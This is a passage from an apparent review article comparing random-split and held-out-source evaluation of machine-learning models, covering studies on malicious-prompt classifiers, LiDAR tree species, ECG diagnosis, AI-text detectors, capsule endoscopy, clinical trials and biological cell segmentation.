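|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
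| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so gaps of one or two points mean little. A gap can also be small because another dataset in the collection closely resembles the one held out. Fomin warns that the method understates how much performance drops in real use when the datasets were made in similar ways.

A classifier trained to name the dataset was right for 89.1% of prompts when it used the same activations, and for 96.6% when it used the activations broken down into separate features. The information needed for the shortcut was therefore available, but it is less clear whether the malicious-prompt classifiers relied on it. Fomin identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the gap. The gap was also 12.5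 points on a group of five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so one-class datasets can't be the whole explanation. The AUC of 0.912 also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, and if their scales differ, some of the fall comes from the pooling.

### The same trees under two splits

A model may score lower on a held-out source just because the examples there are harder. Lee and Benes (2026), in *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets*, avoided this problem by scoring the same examples under both splits. The task was to identify a tree's species from a laser scan, which records the tree as a cloud of 3D points. The benchmark, FOR-species20K, pools 25 datasets that different teams made with ground-based, mobile or airborne scanners.

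Lee and Benes built a model that reached 85.0% on the benchmark's official test, up from the previous best of 79.5%. The training and test sets both draw on all 25 datasets. Of the 33 species, 18 occur in only one dataset. One dataset consists of 1,958 trees of a single species, and the model identified 99.95% of them correctly in random cross-validation.

To test transfer between datasets, they divided the 25 datasets into five groups and held out each group in turn. A species that occurs nowhere else would then vanish from training, and a failure on it would show nothing about the change of source. They therefore scored only species with at least 50 training trees from the same type of scanner in other datasets, and at least 20 held-out trees. This left 5,566 trees of eight species:

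| Species | Trees | Random split | Source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots pine | 3,048 | 96% | 69% |
| Norway spruce | 1,983 | 95% | 55% |
| Silver birch | 210 | 91% | 25% |
| English oak | 182 | 92% | 36% |
| Beech | 44 | 93% | 34% |
| Douglas fir | 43 | 93% | 70% |
| Ash | 32 | 12% | 0% |
| Sycamore | 24 | 79% | 0% |
| All trees | 5,566 | 95% | 60% |

Pine and spruce make up 90% of these trees, so they dominate the overall figure. With every species weighted equally, accuracy fell from 82% to 36%. The drop ranged from 20 to 61 points across the five groups of datasets. Two other networks had similar drops, from 86% to 46% and from 92% to 49%.

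Holding out a source also leaves fewer trees to learn from, which could lower accuracy by itself. Lee and Benes checked this in one of the five groups by randomly removing the same number of trees of each species and scanner type. Accuracy was 94% after random removal and 45% when the held-out datasets were removed, so the drop came from losing the source rather than from having a smaller training set.

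The type of scanner matters too. In a comparison not in the table, the training data still included 1,647 beeches, but none scanned from the air. Accuracy on beeches scanned from the air fell from 90% to 7%.

Lee and Benes removed a held-out dataset's trees of the scored species from the training set but kept its other trees. The model could therefore learn to associate that dataset's scans with the wrong species, which would not happen in a forest it had never seen. This probably accounts for a small part of the 42-point drop, since the drop was 37 points in a check that held out one dataset at a time. However, Lee and Benes chose which version of each model to keep by its score on the held-out trees, which makes the 60% somewhat too high.

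The model's outputs also carried information about the source. A simple classifier using only the model's 33 species probabilities identified the correct dataset for 69% of trees, compared with 19% after the dataset names were randomly shuffled. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable, since a species found in only one dataset identifies that dataset. But scans of the same species also differ between datasets. Another classifier, using measurements of the point cloud, correctly identified which of 13 datasets a Scots pine came from 97% of the time.

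The drop was smaller on PureForest, a French collection of aerial scans. A different network scored 93.6% when patches of forest were split at random and 81.5% when whole forests were held out, a drop of 12 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 18). After allowing for the smaller number of training patches, the drop was about 9 points. It may have been smaller than in the main study because all the scans came from a single national programme, but the network and the unit of measurement also differed.

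### Bias and variance of the two estimates

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how well random and source-based tests predict a finished model's performance at a hospital that has supplied no data. They combined 103,438 electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, from five sources: three in China, one in the United States and one mostly in Germany. The models had to detect 16 diagnoses and normal rhythm.

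Leinonen and colleagues set aside one of five data sources to represent a new hospital and treated the other four as the developer's data. They used those four to estimate performance in two ways: splitting the data at random, and holding out each source in turn. They then trained a final model on all four, tested it on the fifth source and subtracted the result from each estimate. They repeated this with each source as the new hospital.

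An estimate's bias is the average of its five errors, and their standard deviation shows how much the error varies from one new hospital to another. The typical total error is √(bias² + standard deviation²). The table gives these figures for AUC averaged over the diagnoses.

| Model | Random split: bias | Standard deviation | Total error | Sources held out: bias | Standard deviation | Total error |
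|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.112 | 0.113 | 0.159 | −0.006 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | 0.026 | 0.048 | −0.030 | 0.034 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | 0.041 | 0.062 | +0.001 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Boosted trees | +0.068 | 0.033 | 0.076 | +0.004 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

The random split overestimated every model's performance. Holding out sources removed most of this bias but usually made the estimate more variable. The estimate's total error fell by about two thirds for boosted trees and hardly at all for the transformer. Holding out sources underestimated the transformer's performance, as one would expect when each test model is trained on three sources and the final model on four.

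An estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong for a single hospital. For the residual network, the source-based estimate typically missed the actual AUC by 0.137, a large error when guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Five sources are also too few to establish that the estimate's bias is close to zero. If the five errors were independent, the standard error of the measured bias (−0.006) would be about 0.06.

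When the developer had only one source, random cross-validation overestimated performance on new sources in 19 of 20 combinations of source and model, by as much as 0.134. The one exception and the near-exceptions came from the American source. When models trained there were tested on other sources, their average results ranged from a gain of 0.008 to a loss of 0.040, and the transformer lost only 0.001. The same models lost more, between 0.038 and 0.096, when Leinonen and colleagues calculated a single AUC over all diagnoses at once, which is sensitive to how common each diagnosis is.

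A network could identify the source of an electrocardiogram 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. Some models still transferred to new sources with little loss. This is consistent with the pneumonia result, where a model's ability to recognise the hospital did not hurt its performance until disease rates differed between hospitals. Leinonen and colleagues recommend training a source classifier as a routine check. High accuracy from the classifier is a reason to test a model on held-out sources, but it does not predict how well the model will perform on them.

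### How the loss depends on the pair of sources

Detectors of machine-written text can perform much worse on some new sources than their average suggests. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a standard language model, RoBERTa, to separate human from machine writing. On MAGE, a benchmark built from ten text collections such as Yelp reviews and news summaries, the detector had an AUC of 0.982 when all ten collections were in training. When each collection was held out of training in turn, the average AUC was 0.934, and individual results ranged from 0.825 to 0.987.

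AUC averages over every threshold, including ones that no school or journal would accept, so a 5-point drop can understate the loss at a threshold they would use. Shen and colleagues therefore also set the threshold so that only 1% of human texts were wrongly flagged. The detector then caught 80.1% of machine texts in the usual test, 58.8% on average with collections held out, and 27.4% in the worst collection.

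Even these figures are achievable only if someone can set a new threshold for each new kind of text. Without one, the errors are worse. The detector gave 60.4% of human texts from the held-out collections at least a 95% probability of being machine-written.

The next comparison used four whole benchmarks. Each row of the table shows a detector trained on one of them. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, and the second is the share of machine-written texts caught when 1% of human-written texts are wrongly flagged.

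| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE | FAID (academic text) | MIRAGE (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 / 99.9% | 0.533 / 3.4% | 0.785 / 34.0% | 0.752 / 26.2% |
| MAGE | 0.931 / 52.9% | 0.982 / 80.1% | 0.718 / 3.8% | 0.787 / 24.2% |
| FAID | 0.949 / 83.2% | 0.551 / 3.5% | 0.997 / 92.4% | 0.828 / 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 / 89.1% | 0.605 / 11.9% | 0.920 / 4.2% | 0.976 / 78.4% |

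The size of the loss depends on which benchmark the detector is trained on and which it is tested on. A detector trained on MAGE does fairly well on peer reviews, while one trained on peer reviews performs close to chance on MAGE. The MIRAGE detector does better on peer reviews than on held-out text from MIRAGE. On FAID, the same detector has an AUC of 0.920 but detects only 4.2% of machine texts at the strict threshold, because a few human texts receive some of the highest scores.

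A system can also score higher on a new source than on its own test set. Shen and colleagues ran the MAGE detector on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers in five subject areas. The average AUC was 0.988 and the share caught was 89.6%, both higher than on MAGE's own test. HC3 is probably the easier task, because its machine text comes from only one model, an early version of ChatGPT, while MAGE's comes from 27. Differences in difficulty between sources can therefore hide or exaggerate a loss in performance. The tree study avoids this problem by comparing results on identical examples.

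Training on more benchmarks did not reliably help. When Shen and colleagues trained detectors on mixtures of three benchmarks and tested them on FAID, the best had an AUC of 0.828, compared with 0.920 for the detector trained on MIRAGE alone. They ran each transfer experiment with one random seed, so small differences between the results may be due to chance.

### Rankings and gains on held-out sources

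Even if scores fall on data from a new source, a developer may hope that a held-out test set still identifies the best model. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, tested this on capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera. They trained 11 networks on images from a Norwegian hospital to recognise findings such as bleeding and ulcers. They then ranked the networks separately on held-out Norwegian patients, on the German collection Galar, and on the test set of the Capsule Vision 2024 challenge, which comes from a hospital in Delhi. All three rankings used the eight classes that the datasets share.

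The home ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking and 0.19 with the Delhi ranking. The two new sources agreed with each other at only 0.26. Three networks show what this means for a buyer:

| Network | Rank in Norway | Rank in Delhi | Rank in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Choosing the model that scored best on the original source's test set would have been the right decision in Germany but a mediocre one in Delhi. Equipment may partly explain the difference, since the Norwegian hospital used an Olympus capsule that also supplied some of the German images.

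These correlations are imprecise because they come from only 11 networks. An approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 0.9 for the German correlation and from −0.5 to 0.7 for the Delhi one, so the data do not firmly establish that the two differ. Rankings on the two halves of the Norwegian data had a correlation of only 0.57, so some of the reshuffling in Delhi would have happened with new Norwegian patients too. Random seeds seem to matter less. In the two networks that Hanson and Jha retrained, macro F1 varied between runs by about 0.01, while Swin-B's fell from 0.31 in Norway to 0.19 in Delhi. Macro F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alarms that are correct and gives each class equal weight.

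Hanson and Jha also trained 11 versions of two networks on the challenge's own training data. The versions' ranking on the Delhi test had a correlation of −0.21 with their ranking in Germany, which is indistinguishable from zero. The ranking's failure to carry over from Delhi to Germany therefore did not depend on starting from the Norwegian data.

The gain from an improvement can disappear even when the new source is easier. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *What Transfers Under Source Shift?*, asked language models to sort companies' statements about climate risk into four categories. The home source was corporate reports and the new source was a set of example disclosures. Without any examples or extra training, 11 models had an average macro F1 of 58.5 on the reports and 64.3 on the new source. Li and colleagues then tried to improve on this using labelled reports:

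| Method | Gain on reports, in points | Gain on the new source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +14.1 | +3.7 |
| Showing the model similar examples, matched by wording | +8.0 | +0.5 |
| Showing it similar examples, matched by meaning | +7.9 | +1.0 |
| Showing it the same eight random examples each time | +2.9 | +2.3 |

Choosing similar examples works far better than using random ones on the reports, but slightly worse on the new source. A company that adopted the method because of its results on the reports would have ended up with a more complicated system and almost no benefit on the new source. The gains from similar examples on the reports are also a little inflated, because Li and colleagues picked the number of examples for each model by its score on those reports. They compared only two sources, although fine-tuning and similar examples still worked better within a source when they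 swapped the sources' roles. Adding written definitions of the categories to the prompt helped more on the new source than on the reports, perhaps because the new texts closely follow the official wording.

### Patients in different clinical trials

Clinical trials offer a demanding test because trials of the same treatment often measure the same things in the same way. In *Why Validation Matters* (2018), Chekroud used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs, with 1,511 patients in total. The models used 125 measurements from the start of each trial to predict whether a patient's symptom score would fall by at least a quarter within four weeks. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), Chekroud and colleagues reported that models of this kind were accurate within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance in other trials. Training a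 model on several trials at once did not improve its predictions for the remaining one.

Models may transfer poorly between schizophrenia trials because the trials differ too much in their patients and settings. In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation, that models with too many predictors for the number of patients fit chance patterns in the data. The five trials had 1,511 patients, an average of about 300 each, or fewer than three patients per predictor. But fitting chance patterns should also hurt predictions for held-out patients from the same trial, so it could explain why a model fails in a new trial but doesn't explain well why it scores worse there than on a proper held-out test.

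Some such models perform similarly on data from a new source. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) describes models trained separately on 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 people in a first episode of psychosis. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for patients who did and did not reach remission, was between 62.4% and 69% in cross-validation. It was between 63.5% and 65.7% when each group's model predicted outcomes in the other group. A version with eight or nine variables reached 65.3%.

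The transfer is encouraging because the two groups were at different stages of illness. But scores in the training group were modest, and a model that scores 65% when guessing gives 50% has little room to drop. The best result in the training group carried over only partly. Correlations between predicted and actual values of a severity score reached 0.68 in that group but were between 0.4 and 0.5 in the other.

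### Which results reach publication

The studies above report losses from almost nothing to more than 50 points, but they are not a random sample of AI systems. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) gives a broader picture of radiology by reviewing 86 algorithms with both internal and external results. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms, about half of the total, and by at least 0.10 for 21.

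The meta-analysis *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a pooled AUC of 0.93 in 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 in 8 studies with external tests. Models in the external studies detected 83% of cancers, compared with 89% in the internal studies, and correctly cleared about the same share of healthy cases. Because the two groups contain different studies, the 0.03 difference in AUC doesn't measure how much a typical model's performance would drop on external data. If researchers run external tests mainly on their strongest models, the external average will be too high and the apparent drop too small.

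Such selection could affect many studies. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of deep learning studies published between 2015 and 2019, included 535 articles, but only 77 both validated their results externally and allowed a direct comparison of internal and external performance. Some of the rest may report external results that can't be compared in this way, and some developers probably had no outside data. Others may have run an external test and left out a poor result, which a company selling a system has an obvious reason to do.

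Selection can also exaggerate the gap, because a study meant to show that a benchmark misleads makes a stronger paper if the gap is large. Several of the studies above have titles or conclusions that depend on a gap, and the researchers chose collections, such as the one with 11 one-class datasets, in which a random split was likely to give a misleading score. Published medical validations therefore probably understate the usual loss and papers about flawed benchmarks probably overstate it, so neither group gives a figure that a developer could subtract from a held-out score.

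## Biological image segmentation

Many measurements in biology begin with segmentation, the marking of pixels that belong to each object in an image. For example, a researcher testing whether a drug shrinks cells has to outline every cell before measuring its area. One image can contain hundreds of cells (Stillwagon, VandeLoo and colleagues, 2026, *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models*), so few laboratories can outline them all by hand. Most use a model that someone else trained on other laboratories' images, so their own images are a new source for that model.

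Images of the same kind of object vary a great deal between laboratories. Some microscopes record glowing dyes on a black background, while others show unstained living cells in shades of grey. Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue pink and purple, and freezing the tissue instead of preserving it in formalin can change image quality. Magnification determines how many pixels a nucleus covers. *NucFuseRank* (Torbati, Meshcheryakova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of nuclei per 256 × 256-pixel tile ranged from 11.5 to 63.3 across ten public collections of stained tissue. The species imaged and the people who outline the objects also vary.

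### Scoring an outline

The basic score for one object is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the model and the annotator marked divided by the area that at least one of them marked. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the model's area and the annotator's area. Since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), the two scores rank outlines of a single object in the same order, but Dice is higher unless the outlines match perfectly or don't overlap.

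For whole images, researchers usually count objects. A predicted cell is a true positive (TP) if its IoU with an annotated cell is at least 0.5. Other predicted cells are false positives (FP), and annotated cells without a match are false negatives (FN). The F1 score combines the counts:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*UCell* (Kuang, Scalon and Yu, 2026) notes that F1 counts a loose match the same as an exact one if both pass the threshold. Panoptic quality (PQ), which pathology studies often use, multiplies F1 by the average IoU of the matched objects.

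A correct model can lose points when a new laboratory outlines objects differently, and the size of the loss depends on the size of the objects. Suppose a model has learned from annotators who outline round nuclei two pixels outside the edge, and a new laboratory draws exactly along the edge. The model finds every nucleus.

| Radius drawn by the laboratory | Radius drawn by the model | IoU | Dice | F1 at IoU 0.5 |
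|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 22 pixels | 0.83 | 0.90 | 100% |
| 10 pixels | 12 pixels | 0.69 | 0.82 | 100% |
| 4 pixels | 6 pixels | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0% |

At low magnification, the model's F1 is zero even though a biologist counting nuclei from its outlines would get the right number. F1 also depends on which objects the annotators choose to outline. The Cellpose annotators skipped nuclei without a visible cell body. If a laboratory following that convention labels 100 cells and skips 20 such nuclei, a model that outlines all 120 objects gets an F1 of 91%.

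Developers have tried to make models cope with such differences. Kuang and colleagues' model, UCell, learns a separate set of extra inputs for each training dataset, which lets it follow that dataset's labelling conventions. A new laboratory must either use a set learned for another dataset or train one on its own labels. Stillwagon and colleagues account for cells that annotators missed by giving unlabelled pixels only 5% of the normal weight in training. This makes the model less likely to learn to ignore such cells, but it also reduces the penalty for outlining things that aren't cells.

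### Contests across many experiments

Before 2018, methods for segmenting nuclei worked well only under the conditions their developers had tuned them for, according to *nucleAIzer*, a paper on a later method. The 2018 Data Science Bowl was a public contest to find one method that could segment nuclei in any two-dimensional light-microscope image of stained nuclei. *Nucleus segmentation across imaging experiments* (Caicedo, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,891 teams took part. The full dataset has 841 images and 37,333 outlined nuclei from more than 30 experiments (*A Lightweight Modified Adaptive UNet for Nucleus Segmentation*). Teams had four months to prepare and four days for the final round. That round used 106 images from about 15 experiments, according to *Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis*.

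The best entries in the Data Science Bowl found nuclei across many image types without anyone adjusting their settings, so one model can work well on many kinds of experiment. But not every reported Data Science Bowl score comes from the contest's final round. *Microscopic nuclei classification, segmentation, and detection with improved deep convolutional neural networks* used only the contest's training images, 536 for training and 134 for validation and testing. This is an ordinary held-out test, so its result is not comparable with a final-round score.

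Cellpose, released in 2020, extended the same idea beyond nuclei. It is a generalist model, meant to work on new images without retraining. For each pixel, it predicts an arrow that leads towards the centre of the cell, then groups pixels whose arrows lead to the same place. *Different approaches to Imaging Mass Cytometry data analysis* describes Cellpose's training set as a mix of many types of micrograph and pictures of other repeated objects, such as fruit and snail shells.

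A 2022 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked for one model that could segment cells in several types of microscopy. In *The multimodality cell segmentation challenge* (2024), Ma, Xie and colleagues reported a median F1 of 0.897 for the winner, Mediar, and 0.543 for Cellpose. Stringer and Pachitariu, who develop Cellpose, replied in *Transformers do not outperform Cellpose* (2024) that the comparison had impaired their model in several ways. After correcting these problems, they reported 0.861 for Cellpose and 0.826 for Mediar on an updated test set.

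Kuang and colleagues got a third figure, an F1 of only 31%, when they ran a later version of Cellpose, cyto3, on the contest's data without information about cell size. They concede that this is slightly unfair to Cellpose, which can use such information. The three Cellpose figures come from different versions, test images and ways of averaging, so they can't be compared directly. Still, Cellpose's score differed by about 32 points between the disputed set-ups, while the two models were less than 4 points apart in the reply's own figures. A biologist choosing between them should give more weight to a trial on their own images, with the models run as they would normally run them, than to either ranking.

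### Specialists, generalists and fine-tuning

A laboratory can also train a specialist on its own kind of image or fine-tune a generalist. *Data Efficiency and Transfer Robustness in Biomedical Image Segmentation* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) compares these choices using the Cellpose software and two datasets. Cellpose's own dataset is a varied collection of 540 images, and MoNuSeg has 37 images of stained tissue with outlined nuclei. The table gives the average IoU on test images from each dataset.

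| Training data | Cellpose images | MoNuSeg images |
|---|---|---|
| Cellpose only | 0.771 | 0.358 |
| MoNuSeg only | 0.081 | 0.688 |
| Both together | 0.763 | 0.688 |
| Cellpose first, then MoNuSeg | 0.047 | 0.692 |
| Cellpose first, then MoNuSeg plus 5% of the Cellpose data | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| MoNuSeg first, then Cellpose | 0.771 | 0.402 |

Four of these models score between 0.688 and 0.693 on MoNuSeg, so a developer who tested only there would have no reason to prefer one over another. On the Cellpose images, the same four score 0.081, 0.763, 0.047 and 0.720. Training on both datasets together barely lowered performance on either one, while fine-tuning on MoNuSeg alone left the model almost unable to segment the images it was first trained on.

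After training on MoNuSeg and then fine-tuning on Cellpose, the model scores 0.402 on MoNuSeg, barely above the 0.358 of a model that never trained on MoNuSeg. In both directions, then, the fine-tuned model does about as well on the first dataset as if it had never seen it. Zhao and Chen conclude that forgetting is milder from MoNuSeg to Cellpose than in the other direction, but their figures fit a different reading, in which the results differ because a model learns something about stained tissue from the varied Cellpose images and almost nothing about other cells from MoNuSeg.

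Mixing in just 5% of the old data restored most of the lost performance. Mixing in all of it seemed to hurt, with an IoU of only 0.310 on MoNuSeg, but this may have been a failed training run, because training on the same two full datasets together had given 0.688. Zhao and Chen also trained for 500 passes at a high learning rate, and fine-tuning with fewer passes or a lower rate might erase less of what the model had learned.

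They also tested how much the size of the training set matters. A model trained on a selected 30% of the Cellpose data had an IoU of 0.743 on Cellpose images, compared with 0.771 for a model trained on the full set. On the NeurIPS contest's images, which neither model had trained on, the IoU was 0.428 with the smaller set and 0.419 with the full set. The extra data brought no visible benefit on this new source, although scores varied so much from image to image that the difference of 0.009 means little.

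### The same models on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Developers have since built larger general-purpose models on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which was trained to outline objects in everyday photographs. Pachitariu, Rariden and Stringer subtitled their 2025 preprint on one of these, Cellpose-SAM, "superhuman generalization for cellular segmentation". By "superhuman" they mean the model agrees with the reference outlines better than human annotators agree with one another.

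Kuang and colleagues tested Cellpose-SAM and four other models on eight datasets. Their own model, UCell, comes in two sizes and passes each image through the same small block of layers 21 times, which keeps the number of parameters low. They trained it from scratch on four microscopy datasets: Cellpose, LIVECell, TissueNet and the NeurIPS contest data. The "home" column below shows the average F1 over test images from these four. The other columns show results on datasets that UCell was not trained on.

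| Model | Parameters (millions) | Home average | New average | MUSC | Ovules | PBL-HEK | PBL-N2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCell-1024 | 28 | 86.6 | 55.9 | 12.6 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 89.1 |
| UCell-768 | 16 | 85.5 | 56.8 | 11.6 | 67.4 | 66.3 | 81.8 |
| Cellpose-SAM | 308 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 27.4 | 70.8 | 63.6 | 89.5 |
| SAMCell | 91 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 21.5 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 90.2 |
| Cellpose cyto3 | 13 | 51.5 | 52.2 | 27.4 | 58.9 | 36.5 | 85.9 |

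Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 is what chance would give on average. Five models form ten pairs. The home and new averages agree on five and disagree on five, which gives a tau of 0. Some printed F1 scores don't match the precision and recall printed beside them, but recalculating F1 from those columns leaves both rankings unchanged. Ranking by Dice instead gives a tau of 0.2.

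Part of the disagreement arises because only UCell had trained on all four home datasets. Each version of SAMCell, for instance, was trained on a single dataset. A fairer home test uses only the Cellpose images, which contributed to the training of all five models. With this home test, Cellpose-SAM ranks first both at home and on the new datasets, and tau rises to 0.4. A random order of five models would give a tau at least that high about a quarter of the time, so even this is weak evidence that the ranking carries over to new datasets.

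Some models' leads over others also shrank or reversed on the new datasets. UCell-1024 led SAMCell by 22.6 points on the home datasets but trailed it by 2.9 on the new ones, and Cellpose-SAM's lead over Cellpose cyto3 fell from 31 points to 11. A different model scored highest on each of the four new datasets, although the margins on MUSC and PBL-N2A were under one point and the two PBL datasets contain only five images each.

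These results support the narrower claim that Cellpose-SAM generalizes better than its rivals. They don't show whether it is superhuman, because they include no human annotators, but an F1 of 27% on MUSC is hard to reconcile with any broad claim about its performance on cell images. UCell did even worse on MUSC, with a precision of about 7%, so roughly 13 of every 14 cells it outlined were wrong.

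### LIVECell and three unseen datasets

LIVECell, one of the four home datasets above, has 5,239 images of eight types of living cells with very different shapes. Its standard test set covers the same eight types as its training set, so it measures performance on new images of familiar cell types. Stillwagon and colleagues compared performance on this test set with performance on three datasets that none of their models had trained on: the two PBL sets and Glioma C6, which has 30 images of brain tumour cells under varied lighting and magnification.

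DINOCell was trained on 15 labelled datasets, including LIVECell. The main score, maximum matching accuracy (MMA), is the total overlap between paired annotated and predicted cells, divided by the whole area marked by the annotators or the model. Each annotated cell is paired with at most one predicted cell. On LIVECell, DINOCell had an MMA of 0.875, compared with about 0.83 for a version of SAMCell trained only on LIVECell and about 0.81 for Cellpose-SAM.

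On Glioma C6, DINOCell again scored highest, at 0.737. The LIVECell specialist, which had ranked second on the held-out test, outlined no cells in the dataset. Cellpose-SAM, which had ranked below the specialist on the held-out test, missed more than half the cells in many images and all of them in some. The version of SAMCell trained on Cellpose images came second on all three new datasets, scoring about 0.51 on Glioma C6. The held-out test therefore identified the best model but didn't predict that the second-ranked model would fail completely.

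DINOCell's lead on the new datasets is probably somewhat overstated, because those datasets in effect served as validation data for DINOCell but not for competing methods. Stillwagon and colleagues compared several output formats and kept the one that scored best on both the home test and the new datasets. They also decided against using stronger image distortions in training, partly because these lowered scores on the new datasets.

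The choice of score also matters. Stillwagon and colleagues rank SAMCell above Cellpose-SAM on PBL-HEK, but Cellpose-SAM has the higher F1 score in Kuang and colleagues' results. There, 87% of Cellpose-SAM's outlines were correct, but it found only 47% of the cells. SAMCell's outlines were correct 72% of the time, and it found 52% of the cells. Stillwagon and colleagues gave unlabelled areas less weight in their scoring, which reduces the penalty for false outlines and so favours SAMCell. This probably explains at least part of the disagreement.

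The pretraining experiments measure gains rather than rankings. DINOCell starts from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabelled photographs, then continues training on 130,000 unlabelled microscope images. The table shows how much two kinds of pretraining changed MMA compared with no pretraining.

| Pretraining | Home test sets | PBL-HEK | PBL-N2A | Glioma C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
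| Photographs, then microscope images | +30% | +52% | +36% | +285% |
| Microscope images only | +7% | +14% | +4% | −5% |

Full pretraining helped more on every new dataset than on the home tests, so a developer who relied only on the home tests would have underestimated its value. On Glioma C6, full pretraining raised MMA from about 0.19 to 0.74. For pretraining on microscope images alone, the home tests would have led to the wrong conclusion about one new dataset in three. Most of the benefit of full pretraining seems to come from the photographs, because adding the microscope images to DINOv2 made almost no difference except for a 6% gain on Glioma C6.

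### Which training datasets transfer best

Torbati and colleagues compared training datasets instead of models. They took ten collections of stained tissue images with hand-drawn outlines of nuclei, set aside 14 images from each, and pooled these into one test set of 140. They trained two networks, HoVerNeXt and CellViT, separately on each collection's remaining images. One collection, DSB, consists of the stained-tissue images from the Data Science Bowl. The table gives PQ in percent on the pooled test set.

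| Training dataset | Training tiles | HoVerNeXt | CellViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCNS | 1,342 | 55.7 | 55.1 |
| PUMA | 3,056 | 55.8 | 54.7 |
| MoNuSeg | 592 | 53.4 | 55.1 |
| CPM17 | 285 | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| TNBC | 144 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| NuInsSeg | 2,604 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| CoNSeP | 432 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| MoNuSAC | 2,692 | 47.3 | 40.4 |
| DSB | 186 | 43.8 | 38.4 |
| CryoNuSeg | 64 | 35.6 | 40.8 |

Training data mattered far more than network. The best and worst datasets differed by 17 points when averaged over the two networks, while the networks differed by only 0.3 points when averaged over the datasets. The ranking of the datasets was also similar for both networks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. A dataset's size does not reliably predict its quality, since CPM17 beat two datasets with about nine times as many tiles. Torbati and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images and the quality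 of the annotations also matter.

A tenth of the test images come from the same source as the training data, so the table mixes one home test with nine new-source tests. To separate them, Torbati and colleagues calculated an index for each pair of datasets:

C = (P(i, j) + P(j, j)) / (2 P(j, j))

The index C equals 0.5 + 0.5 × P(i, j)/P(j, j), where P(i, j) is the score on dataset j after training on dataset i. It ranged from 0.60 to 1.08, but the constant 0.5 makes the losses look smaller than they are. In the worst case, a network trained on NuInsSeg and tested on CoNSeP reached only 20% of the score of a network trained on CoNSeP itself. Torbati and colleagues suggest 0.87 as a possible threshold for C, which only PCNS meets on all ten test subsets. An index of 0.87 still allows a score about a quarter lower than that of a network trained on the test dataset's own source.

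Training on PUMA gave a 16% higher score on CryoNuSeg than training on CryoNuSeg itself. CryoNuSeg had only 16 images left for training, so the much larger PUMA dataset was more useful. HoVerNeXt also did better on TNBC after training on CPM17 than after training on TNBC's own images.

Training on nine combined datasets raised panoptic quality (PQ) on the pooled test set from 55.7% to 63.9% for HoVerNeXt and from 55.1% to 62.3% for CellViT. Some of this gain does not reflect better performance on new sources, because the combined training set includes nine of the ten test sources. Only CryoNuSeg was still new to the models, and on it HoVerNeXt scored 52.0% and CellViT scored 49.0%.

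A model can also have the higher average across sources but score lower on most of them. Torbati and colleagues trained both networks on PanNuke, a larger collection with partly automatic outlines. HoVerNeXt had a slightly higher average, 60.1% against 59.2% for CellViT. CellViT scored higher on seven of the ten test subsets, and its average was lower only because it scored 38% on DSB, compared with 57% for HoVerNeXt. A laboratory whose images resemble those seven subsets might reasonably choose CellViT, while one that doesn't know what its images will look like has a reason to prefer HoVerNeXt.

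Adjusting the colours of all images to a common standard helped on three training datasets and hurt on four, and HoVerNeXt's average PQ fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. Varying the stain colours during training had worked much better for tumour detection on Camelyon17, so the usefulness of such corrections depends on the task and the data.

### Ranking models by the stability of their predictions

In *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift*, Talks, Marchesini and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rank models without labelled images, which biologists choosing a model from an online repository usually lack. Their models for finding mitochondria had similar held-out scores on their own sources but performed very differently on new ones. Similarity between the old and new data did not reliably predict which models would do well. For example, two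 networks trained on the same rat dataset gave markedly different results on new data.

The method, consistency-based model ranking, has these steps:

1. Run a model on an image from the new source.
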